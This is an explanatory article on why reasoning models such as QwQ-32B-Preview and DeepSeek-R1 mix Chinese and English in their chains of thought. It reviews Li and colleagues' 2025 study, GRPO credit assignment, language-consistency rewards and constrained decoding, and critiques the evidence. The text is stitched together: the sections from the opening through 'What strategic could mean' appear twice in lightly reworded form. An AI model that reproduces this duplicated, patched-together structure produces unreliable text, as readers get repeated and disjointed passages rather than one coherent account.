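# Chinese–English language mixing in the reasoning traces of AI models

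## What language mixing is and how training produces it

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some of these models show language mixing, which is the use of more than one natural language within a single trace, not counting formulas and code. For example, a model given a maths problem in Chinese may reason mostly in Chinese, switch to English for a word or a sentence, and then return to Chinese. Each change of language is called a switch, or a code-switch in linguistics.

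*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The problem, posed in Chinese, asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), meaning its distance r from the origin and its angle θ. The trace opens in Chinese with the usual formulas, followed by a caveat that the formula for the angle fails when x = 0, "因为除法会undefined" (because the division will be undefined). The next line starts in English, "given point is (0,3)", but the text soon returns to Chinese with "首先计算r" (first compute r). A later sentence mixes the two languages in "从positive x-axis 逆时针转到positive y-axis" (turning anticlockwise from the positive x-axis to the positive y-axis), which makes an angle of π/2 radians. The final answer, (3, π/2), is correct.

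Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argue that a particular kind of reinforcement learning causes language mixing and that mixing makes answers more accurate. They conclude that it is "a strategic reasoning behavior" and more than a side effect of learning from text in two languages.

### How reasoning models learn

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then usually add two more steps, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the reasoning models built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and adjusts it towards those that earn a high reward. In the older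 form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people prefer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's outputs with an automatic check instead of human preferences. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning, so a trace in Chinese, English or both earned the same reward if it led to the same answer.

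The algorithm that turned those rewards into changes in the model was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples a group of answers to one problem (DeepSeek used 16), gives each a reward r, and computes how far each stands above or below its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the other 12 earn 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Two other terms in the formula keep each update small.

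An answer's advantage applies to every token in it. If a successful trace contains some English words, training reinforces them whether or not they contributed to the answer. Over thousands of problems, chance associations tend to cancel out. But if a language switch accompanies good reasoning without contributing to it, training can go on reinforcing the switch indefinitely. Reinforcement of a habit is therefore weak evidence that the habit itself is useful.

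### The first reports

Developers noticed language mixing before anyone had a theory to explain it. When Alibaba's model team, Qwen, released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, it listed language mixing first among the model's limitations. In a longer version of the release notes, Qwen warned that the model might switch languages unexpectedly, which "reflects the model's broad knowledge base" but could make responses less coherent. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported the same problem in R1-Zero, which was "occasionally combining English and Chinese" in one chain of thought. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek suspected that the cause was the pretraining data, most of which was in those two languages. They treated the mixing as a defect, and for the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a language consistency reward, which increased with the share of a trace written in the intended language.

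That same month, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began posting that it had switched to Chinese, Persian or other languages on questions asked in English. One user, whose conversation had contained no Chinese, asked, "Why did it randomly start thinking in Chinese?" TechSpot collected several explanations. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suggested that the cause was expert-written reasoning data that Chinese firms supply to AI companies. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, compared the behaviour with a personal habit of doing maths in Chinese, where each digit takes one syllable. The computer scientist Matthew Guzdial doubted that the model represented languages as separate things to choose between.

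OpenAI had given no official explanation, and outsiders had no way to find one. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told reporters that nobody can back up such an observation about a system this opaque. OpenAI also showed users only a model-written summary of o1's trace, so the Chinese they saw may not have matched what was in the trace itself. The o1 posts are good evidence that people saw something odd, but we can infer little about the cause from them. The measurements come from QwQ and DeepSeek's models because those models expose their full traces.

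### Counting switches

Language mixing is awkward to measure in maths because Chinese mathematicians also write "sin x" and "triangle ABC" in Latin letters. Li and colleagues therefore first remove formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters, then look for runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters. They discard single letters, function names such as "cos", common variable names, and strings of two or three capitals, which usually label points in a figure. They record a switch wherever a remaining run in one script follows a remaining run in the other.

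By this rule, the lone word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence counts as two switches, one into English and one back. A Chinese trace that ends with the English heading "Final Answer" counts as mixed even if it contains no other English. The method takes little compute and is consistent, but it doesn't measure how much a switch has to do with the reasoning. It works because Chinese and English use different scripts, so it would not help with English and French.

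### Comparing models across training stages

Li and colleagues ran this count on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, in the English original and in a Chinese translation made by a language model and corrected by hand. They tested two families of models, each with members from different stages of training. With Chinese prompts the families looked like this:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Answers that mix | Tokens per switch | Average length in tokens |
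|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 668 | 1,041 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, RLHF | 8.8% | 1,987 | 672 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 1,580 |
| QwQ-32B | includes RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 3,420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, RLHF | 8.4% | 3,575 | 1,441 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 7,049 | 1,863 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RLVR, language consistency reward | 27.1% | 688 | 2,413 |

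(The lengths come from runs that cut answers off at 4,096 tokens.)

With English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 0.6% of its answers (three of 500 problems), and neither R1 model did so in any. The switch is therefore almost always from Chinese into English. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that English remains the preferred language for reasoning in QwQ-32B-Preview.

They explain the Chinese results by three stages of training. Pretraining on web text, some of which mixes languages, leaves a little mixing in the model. SFT and RLHF then suppress it, because the example answers are mostly in one language and people prefer to read answers in one language. RLVR lifts this constraint, and mixing rises sharply. The Qwen family fits this pattern well, with mixing at 14.8% after the first stage, 8.8% after the second and 77.4% after the third. They suggest that the drop to 29.2%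 in the later QwQ-32B may mean Alibaba had added some constraint on language by then.

But reasoning models write longer traces, which gives them more places to switch. Li and colleagues tried to correct for this by prompting the ordinary models to reason at length, but QwQ-32B's traces were still five times as long as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's. Tokens per switch is therefore a fairer measure. QwQ-32B switches about once every 590 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 once every 690, while the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, which has had no reinforcement learning, switches once every 670. Only QwQ-32B-Preview switches far more often than the pretrained model. The rates for the other two reasoning models are equally consistent with a milder claim, that SFT and RLHF suppress mixing and later training lets it return to its earlier level.

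R1-Zero is a bigger problem. It ought to be the showpiece, as the one model here that went from pretraining to RLVR with nothing in between and no reward for consistency. Yet it mixed in only 10.9% of its answers, less than the pretrained Qwen model and far less than R1, which DeepSeek had trained specifically to mix less. Its switches were also the rarest in the table. (DeepSeek's own pretrained model, the natural baseline, is no help: it mixed in 32.2% of answers, but Li and colleagues set it aside because it rambled into irrelevant text and often failed to stop.)

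They suggest that greedy decoding may explain the result. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, whereas ordinary use samples at random in proportion to the probabilities. If an English word is usually R1-Zero's second choice, greedy decoding will never produce it. The explanation is plausible, and Guo and colleagues had already warned against using greedy decoding for long reasoning because they found that it made models repeat themselves and made results vary a lot between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different moments in training. But Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model in the comparison, so it would have to suppress far more switches in R1-Zero than in R1, and nobody has shown that it does. DeepSeek's word "occasionally" is a reasonable description of 10.9%, so the conflict is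 over whether R1-Zero mixes languages more than R1 does.

Li and colleagues also measured mixing before and after distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's output, though they make little of the comparison. DeepSeek used SFT to train the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces produced while developing R1. Although DeepSeek had filtered the traces to remove mixed languages, the resulting model mixed languages in 21.2% of its Chinese answers, up from 14.8% before. Its switches were further apart, at about 1,290 tokens against 670, so the extra mixing may just reflect traces twice as long. Either way, a model can end up with a mixing rate close to R1's without going through RLVR itself.

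### Following one training run

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether reinforcement learning increases language mixing, so it is better to follow a single model through training. Guo and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Its traces became steadily less consistent in language as reinforcement learning went on, but their consistency stayed stable when training included the language consistency reward. This is probably the cleanest evidence that this kind of training can increase mixing, though it doesn't explain why.

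Li and colleagues went looking for the reason in a smaller model, Tina-Open-RS1. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, had made it as an exercise in cheap training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it with a GRPO-style algorithm, updating only a small set of added weights. They also published checkpoints from along the way. Li and colleagues had several of these answer MATH500 problems, then compared the scores of mixed and monolingual answers:

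| Training step | Answers that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, monolingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Data from step 600 illustrate the proposed mechanism. Mixed answers make up 57.8% of answers and score 0.662 on average, while the remaining 42.2% score 0.407. The overall average is 0.578 × 0.662 + 0.422 × 0.407, or about 0.554, so mixed answers score about 0.11 above it on average and monolingual ones about 0.15 below. GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above average, so the updated model should mix more. The next round of sampling then contains more mixed answers, and the process repeats. Once every answer is mixed, there are no monolingual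 answers left for comparison, and nothing in the reward moves the model back toward using one language.

This account matches how GRPO works, but the data behind it are thin. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of answers out of 64 (57.8% is 37 of them), so each step's sample was very likely 64 answers. Li and colleagues write that mixing rises progressively and that mixed answers consistently do better, but the share of mixed answers fell between steps 400 and 600, and at step 1,200 the monolingual answers scored higher, 0.611 against 0.555. Under GRPO, mixing should then have declined, but it rose to 100%. The result at step 1,200 is no firmer than the others, since with a sample of 64 it rests on nine monolingual answers, and one fewer correct among them would have put the mixed answers ahead.

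The comparison also measures the reported gaps from the average over the whole sample, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same problem. If the monolingual answers came disproportionately from harder problems, they would score worse on average even if language made no difference on any single problem.

The prompts in this experiment were in English. In Li and colleagues' large comparison, English prompts produced no mixing in R1 or the two distilled models tested. Here, a smaller distilled model mixed languages in a quarter of its answers before the new training began, and eventually in all of them. Random sampling, which is needed to compare several answers to one problem, may explain part of the difference. Still, this model's use of Chinese to answer English questions is quite different from QwQ-32B-Preview's use of English words to answer Chinese ones, so a mechanism found in one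 model may not operate in the other.

The starting model's average score of about 0.32 is also oddly low, because Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on the full MATH500 at 82.6%. That accuracy rose only to 84.0% at the best checkpoint of the training run. Either these problems were unusually hard or the score measures something besides correct answers. The second explanation is more likely, because on a sample of 64 the averages are possible only if some answers earned half points. Wang and colleagues trained for format as well as accuracy, and the best checkpoint of this run came about a third of the way through the training data. In most of their runs, format scores and answer lengths became unstable around the best checkpoint or soon after it. The steps at which every answer was mixed probably fall in that later period, when the model was no longer getting better at maths.

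A larger gap, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that models trained with RLVR have usually gone through SFT and other stages as well. They call their claim that RLVR promotes mixing "preliminary" because they lack controlled versions that differ in only one stage. That caution seems right. Reinforcement learning that ignores the language of the trace can let mixing grow, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model showed, but the amount varies enormously between training recipes. The evidence that mixing grows because mixed answers score better comes from one small model and a few dozen answers per checkpoint.

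### What "strategic" could mean

Calling the habit a strategy can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that models get more answers right on average when they are free to mix languages. The main evidence is an experiment in which QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on Chinese MATH500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points when researchers blocked it from using English. The correlational evidence is more complicated. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* finds patterns in more than 80,000 traces, as part of a project on teaching models to switch languages more effectively.

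## What language mixing is and how training produces it

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some of these models mix languages, which means they use more than one natural language within a single trace, not counting formulas and code. For example, a model given a maths problem in Chinese may reason mostly in Chinese, switch to English for a word or a sentence, and then return to Chinese. Each change from one language to the other is called a switch, or a code-switch in linguistics.

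*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The problem, posed in Chinese, asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), which are its distance r from the origin and its angle θ. The trace opens in Chinese with the usual formulas, followed by a remark that the formula for the angle fails when x = 0, "因为除法会undefined" (because the division will be undefined). The next line starts in English with "given point is (0,3)", but the text soon returns to Chinese with "首先计算r" (first compute r). A later sentence mixes the two languages in the phrase "从positive x-axis 逆时针转到positive y-axis" (turning anticlockwise from the positive x-axis to the positive y-axis), which makes an angle of π/2 radians. The final answer, (3, π/2), is correct.

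Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argue that a particular kind of reinforcement learning causes models to mix Chinese and English in their reasoning, and that mixing can make their answers more accurate. They conclude that mixing is "a strategic reasoning behavior" and more than a side effect of learning from text in two languages.

### How reasoning models learn

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then usually add two more steps, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both in its account of the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and adjusts it towards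 those that earn a high reward. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people prefer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of human preferences to score a model's output. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from the pretrained model without SFT. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward, so a trace in Chinese, English or both received the same reward if it led to the same answer.

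The algorithm that turned those rewards into changes in the model was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples a group of answers to one problem (DeepSeek used 16), gives each a reward r, and computes how far each stands above or below its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point while the other 12 earn 0, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Two other terms in the formula keep any single update small.

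An answer's advantage applies to every token in it, whether or not that token contributed to the result. If a successful trace contains some English words, training reinforces those words too. Over thousands of problems, chance associations between English words and success tend to cancel out. But if language switches regularly accompany good reasoning, training can keep reinforcing them even if they contribute nothing to it. Reinforcement of a habit is therefore weak evidence that the habit is useful.

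### The first reports

Developers noticed the mixing early. When Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, it listed language mixing first among the model's limitations. In a longer version of the release notes, the team warned that the model might switch languages unexpectedly, and added that this "reflects the model's broad knowledge base" but could make responses less coherent. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported the same problem in R1-Zero, which was "occasionally combining English and Chinese" in one chain of thought. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek suspected the pretraining data, most of which was in those two languages. They treated the mixing as a defect, and for the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a language consistency reward based on the share of a trace written in the intended language.

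That same month, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reported that it had switched to Chinese, Persian or other languages while working on questions asked in English. One user asked, "Why did it randomly start thinking in Chinese?" after a conversation that contained no Chinese. TechSpot reported several possible explanations. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suggested that the switching came from expert-written reasoning data that Chinese firms supply to AI companies. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, compared it to a personal habit of doing maths in Chinese, where each digit takes one syllable. The computer scientist Matthew Guzdial doubted that the model had any concept of separate languages.

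OpenAI had given no official explanation, and outsiders had no way to find one. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said that nobody can back up such an observation about a system this opaque. OpenAI also showed users only a model-written summary of o1's trace, so the Chinese they saw might have differed from the Chinese in the trace, or the trace might have contained none. The o1 posts are good evidence that people saw something odd, but they reveal little about its cause. The measurements come from QwQ and DeepSeek's models, which expose their full traces.

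### Counting switches

Language switches are harder to count in mathematical text because Chinese mathematicians also write expressions such as "sin x" and "ABC" in Latin letters. Li and colleagues therefore first remove formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters. They then find runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, discarding single letters, function names such as "cos", common variable names, and strings of two or three capitals, which usually label points in a figure. They count a switch wherever a remaining run in one script follows a remaining run in the other.

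By this rule, the word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence counts as two switches, one into English and one back. A Chinese trace that ends with the English heading "Final Answer" counts as mixed even if it contains no other English. The method is easy to apply and consistent, but it relies on Chinese and English having different scripts, so it wouldn't work for English and French. It also doesn't measure how much a switch has to do with the reasoning.

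### Comparing models across training stages

Li and colleagues ran this count on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, in English and in a Chinese translation that a language model produced and the researchers corrected. They tested two families of models, each with members from different stages of training. With Chinese prompts the families looked like this:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Answers that mix | Tokens per switch | Average length in tokens |
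|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 668 | 1,041 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, RLHF | 8.8% | 1,987 | 672 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 1,580 |
| QwQ-32B | includes RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 3,420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, RLHF | 8.4% | 3,575 | 1,441 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 7,049 | 1,863 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RLVR, language consistency reward | 27.1% | 688 | 2,413 |

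(The lengths come from runs that cut answers off at 4,096 tokens.)

With English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 0.6% of its answers (three of 500 problems), and both R1 models mixed them in none. The mixing is therefore almost always from Chinese into English. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that English remains the dominant language for reasoning in QwQ-32B-Preview.

They think the Chinese results reflect the stages of training. Models learn a little mixing in pretraining, because some web text mixes languages. SFT and RLHF then suppress it, because the example answers are mostly in one language and people prefer answers in one language. RLVR lifts this constraint, and mixing increases sharply. The Qwen family fits this explanation well, with mixing falling from 14.8% after pretraining to 8.8% after SFT and RLHF, then rising to 77.4% after RLVR. Mixing fell to 29.2% in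 the later QwQ-32B, which they suggest may be because Alibaba had added some constraint on language by then.

Reasoning models write longer traces, though, and a longer trace has more places to switch. Li and colleagues prompted the ordinary models to reason at length, but QwQ-32B's traces are still five times as long as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's. Tokens per switch is a fairer measure, and much of the contrast disappears when it is used. QwQ-32B switches about once every 590 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 once every 690. The pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, which has had no reinforcement learning, switches once every 670. Only QwQ-32B-Preview switches far more often than that. For QwQ-32B, at least, the numbers fit just as well with the milder claim that SFT and RLHF hold mixing down and later training lets it return to its pretrained level.

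R1-Zero is a bigger problem. It ought to be the showpiece, as the one model here that went from pretraining to RLVR with nothing in between and no reward for consistency. Yet it mixed in only 10.9% of its answers, less than the pretrained Qwen model and far less than R1, which DeepSeek had trained specifically to mix less. Its switches were also the rarest in the table. (DeepSeek's own pretrained model, the natural baseline, is no help. It mixed in 32.2% of answers, but Li and colleagues set it aside because it rambled into irrelevant text and often failed to stop.)

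They suggest that greedy decoding may be to blame. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, whereas ordinary use samples at random according to the probabilities. If an English word is R1-Zero's second most probable token, greedy decoding will never produce it. The explanation is plausible, and Guo and colleagues advise against greedy decoding for long reasoning because they found that it made models repeat themselves and made results vary a lot between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training. But Li and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model in the comparison, so it would have to hide far more switches in R1-Zero than in R1, and nobody has shown that it does. DeepSeek's word "occasionally" is also a reasonable description of 10.9%, so the conflict is mainly over whether R1-Zero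 mixes languages more than R1 does.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces produced on the way to R1. This is distillation, a form of SFT in which one model learns by imitating another's output. DeepSeek had filtered the traces to remove mixed languages. In a result they give little weight, Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still mixed languages in 21.2% of its Chinese answers, up from 14.8% before fine-tuning. Within its traces, it switched languages less often than the original model, about every 1,290 tokens rather than every 670, so the increase may just reflect traces twice as long. Either way, a model can reach a mixing rate not far below R1's without going through RLVR itself.

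### Following one training run

The effect of reinforcement learning on language mixing is easier to isolate by tracking one model through training. Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. Guo and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Its traces gradually became less consistent in language as reinforcement learning went on, but they stayed stable when the training included the language consistency reward. This is probably the cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning can increase mixing, though it doesn't explain why.

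Li and colleagues went looking for the reason in a smaller model, Tina-Open-RS1. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, had made it as an exercise in cheap training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it with a GRPO-style algorithm, updating only a small set of added weights. They also published checkpoints from along the way. Li and colleagues had several of these answer MATH500 problems, then compared the scores of mixed and monolingual answers:

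| Training step | Answers that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, monolingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Step 600 illustrates the proposed mechanism. Mixed answers make up 57.8% of the total and score 0.662 on average, while the remaining 42.2%, which are monolingual, average 0.407. The overall average is 0.578 × 0.662 + 0.422 × 0.407, or about 0.554. A typical mixed answer therefore scores about 0.11 above the average and a typical monolingual one about 0.15 below it. GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above average, so the model should produce more mixed answers in the next round of sampling, and the process repeats. Once every answer is mixed,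 no monolingual answers remain for comparison, and nothing in the reward reverses the mixing.

The account is neat and matches how GRPO works, but it rests on little data. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of answers out of 64 (57.8% is 37 of them), so the sample at each step was very likely 64 answers. Li and colleagues write that mixing rises progressively and that mixed answers consistently do better, but the share of mixed answers fell between steps 400 and 600, and monolingual answers scored higher at step 1,200, 0.611 against 0.555. Under GRPO, mixing should then have declined, but it rose to 100%. The result at step 1,200 is also weak evidence. If the sample was 64, only nine answers were monolingual, and one fewer correct answer among them would have put their score below that of the mixed answers.

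The comparison also measures the reported gaps from the average over the whole sample, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same problem. If the monolingual answers came disproportionately from harder problems, they would score worse overall even if language made no difference on any single problem.

The prompts in this experiment were in English. In the large comparison, English prompts produced no mixing in R1 or in the two distilled models that Li and colleagues tested. Here a smaller distilled model mixed languages in a quarter of its answers before the new training began, and eventually in all of them. Part of the difference may come from random sampling, which is needed to compare several answers to one problem. But putting Chinese into every answer to an English question is quite different from borrowing English words for Chinese questions, as QwQ-32B-Preview did, and the two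 behaviors may not share a mechanism.

The starting model's average score of about 0.32 here is also oddly low, since Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on the full MATH500 at 82.6%, and that of the training run's best checkpoint at 84.0%. Either these problems were unusually hard or the score measures something besides correct answers. With a sample of 64, the averages are only possible if some answers earned half points, which favours the second explanation, and Wang and colleagues did reward format as well as accuracy. They found that the best checkpoint of this run came about a third of the way through the training data. In most of their runs, format scores and answer lengths became unstable around the best checkpoint or soon after it. The steps at which every answer mixed languages probably came after this run's best checkpoint, when the model was no longer getting better at maths.

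Li and colleagues call their claim that RLVR promotes mixing "preliminary", because models trained with RLVR have usually gone through SFT and other stages too, and they lack controlled versions that isolate one stage. That caution seems right. Reinforcement learning that ignores the language of the trace can let mixing grow, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model showed. But the amount of mixing varies greatly between training recipes, and the evidence that it grows because mixed answers score better comes from one small model and 64 answers per checkpoint.

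### What "strategic" could mean

Calling the habit a strategy can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

Mixing may be useful on average, in that a model free to mix gets more answers right than it otherwise would. The main support is an experiment in which QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on Chinese MATH500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points when Li and colleagues blocked it from using English. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), a study of more than 80,000 traces in a wider range of languages, reports that correct answers correlate with a more even mix of languages and with switches that preserve the meaning, but also with reasoning mainly in English. Dense switching correlates with wrong answers. These results suggest that the usefulness of mixing depends a good deal on how a model does it.

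The claim that training produces language mixing can mean that training reinforced mixing because mixed answers earned more reward. The Tina checkpoints are the evidence for this account of how the habit arose. Because GRPO spreads credit over a whole trace, mixing could be reinforced this way without contributing to the answer. Mixing could also be useful but left over from pretraining, with no reinforcement from reward.

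Calling language mixing strategic can also mean that the model switches only where switching helps, which is closest to what people mean when they call a bilingual speaker strategic. An average gain can't establish this, because a model that switched at random might still gain overall by spending more of each trace in the language in which it was better at maths. Testing the idea requires running the trace with and without each individual switch to see whether the answer changes.

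## What happens to accuracy when a model is held to one language

If language mixing helps a model reason, stopping it should lower the model's accuracy. Researchers have tried to stop it in two ways. Some reward the model during training for keeping to one language. Others block the words of one language as the trained model writes.

### Rewarding consistency during training

DeepSeek's language consistency reward is a simple fraction, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

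language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 500-word Chinese trace with 20 English words scores 480/500, or 0.96, for language. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward, so a correct answer with a few stray English words still gets a much higher reward than a wrong answer in pure Chinese. The pressure to stay in one language is strongest on problems the model can already solve. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group are correct, their rewards differ only in the language score. Suppose half the traces score 1 and half score 0.96. The group average is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the pure traces get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so 20 English words can lower a trace's advantage here almost as much as a wrong answer does in other groups.

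DeepSeek tested how this reward affects accuracy by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without it. The results are in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The model's traces stayed consistent only when training included the reward. Its scores on AIME, an American maths competition, were about the same either way, but its scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were slightly lower with the reward.

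The ablation used a small distilled model, not R1 itself, and the loss was in coding. In maths, the reward lowered accuracy little or not at all. Later papers often cite the result as evidence that suppressing mixing hurt R1. Li and colleagues do so in their abstract and give it as a motivation for their study, which tested only maths. The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* can be read that way because it mentions only a "slight degradation in the model's performance".

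Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, found a larger drop in accuracy with the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on maths problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then tested it in ten languages. The model averaged 65.4% when rewarded only for correct answers, and 58.6% when they added a bonus for language consistency a tenth the size of the full reward.

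However, when the model trained on correctness alone was asked questions in the five training languages, none of its responses stayed in the language of the question. Zhang and colleagues explain that it had learned to think and answer in English. The consistency bonus therefore stopped a model from using English rather than from mixing languages. On Chinese questions, which were not in the training data, the model mostly kept to Chinese under either reward, and the accuracy gap was much smaller (63.6% against 61.2%).

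Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule. Any response in which a language detector found a second language scored −1, even if the answer was right, and correct answers earned an extra reward for following the same intermediate steps as the model's own English reasoning. The model trained this way averaged 58.9% after one round of training and 65.0% after two, almost level with the model that had drifted into English. The comparison favours the strict rule, which had an extra round and an extra reward. Still, it suggests that a model can recover much of the lost accuracy by training in the required language.

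### Blocking English as the model writes

Li and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to one language only after its training had finished. They chose this model partly because DeepSeek's language-consistency reward had made R1 a poor subject for studying mixing. They used constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token of the forbidden language at each step and the model continues with the most probable token that remains.

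In the polar-coordinates problem, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "因为除法会" (because the division will be) and then "undefined". If English were blocked, the model would have to continue in Chinese, perhaps with "无意义" (meaningless). Each token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the trace may change too.

The software can't block all Latin letters, because formulas need them. It switches to a maths mode at an opening bracket and leaves it at the matching closing one. Outside brackets, it uses each character's Unicode number to tell Chinese from English. Some Chinese characters take two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself, so the software also has to recognise those pairs.

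On the Chinese version of MATH500, holding the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A paired t-test, which compares the two results problem by problem, gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the test was two-sided, a net loss of 28 problems with that p-value implies that about 80 problems changed outcome when the model worked without English. Roughly 54 went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right.

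The result was reversed on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank maths questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model did better when it could write only Chinese than when it could mix languages freely. Li and colleagues think this is because the model is stronger in Chinese on these problems, probably because its pretraining data included many similar ones in Chinese, but still tends to switch into English. Its unrestricted scores, 87.7% with Chinese prompts and 84.3% with English ones, are consistent with this explanation. However, with so few questions, each is worth 0.85 percentage points, so a modest gap could easily be luck.

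### Is it the mixing or the English?

The MATH500 experiment shows that blocking English made this model worse at these problems. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that mixing itself improves reasoning, but there are at least two other explanations for the result.

One possible explanation is that the blocking itself lowers accuracy. QwQ-32B-Preview was not trained under such a restriction, so blocking its most likely next word hundreds of tokens into a trace may disrupt its reasoning, whatever language that word is in. Li and colleagues concede that hard constraints "may inherently reduce performance". A good control would be to block an equal number of Chinese words the model was about to use, each time leaving a Chinese synonym available. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the loss would have little to do with English.

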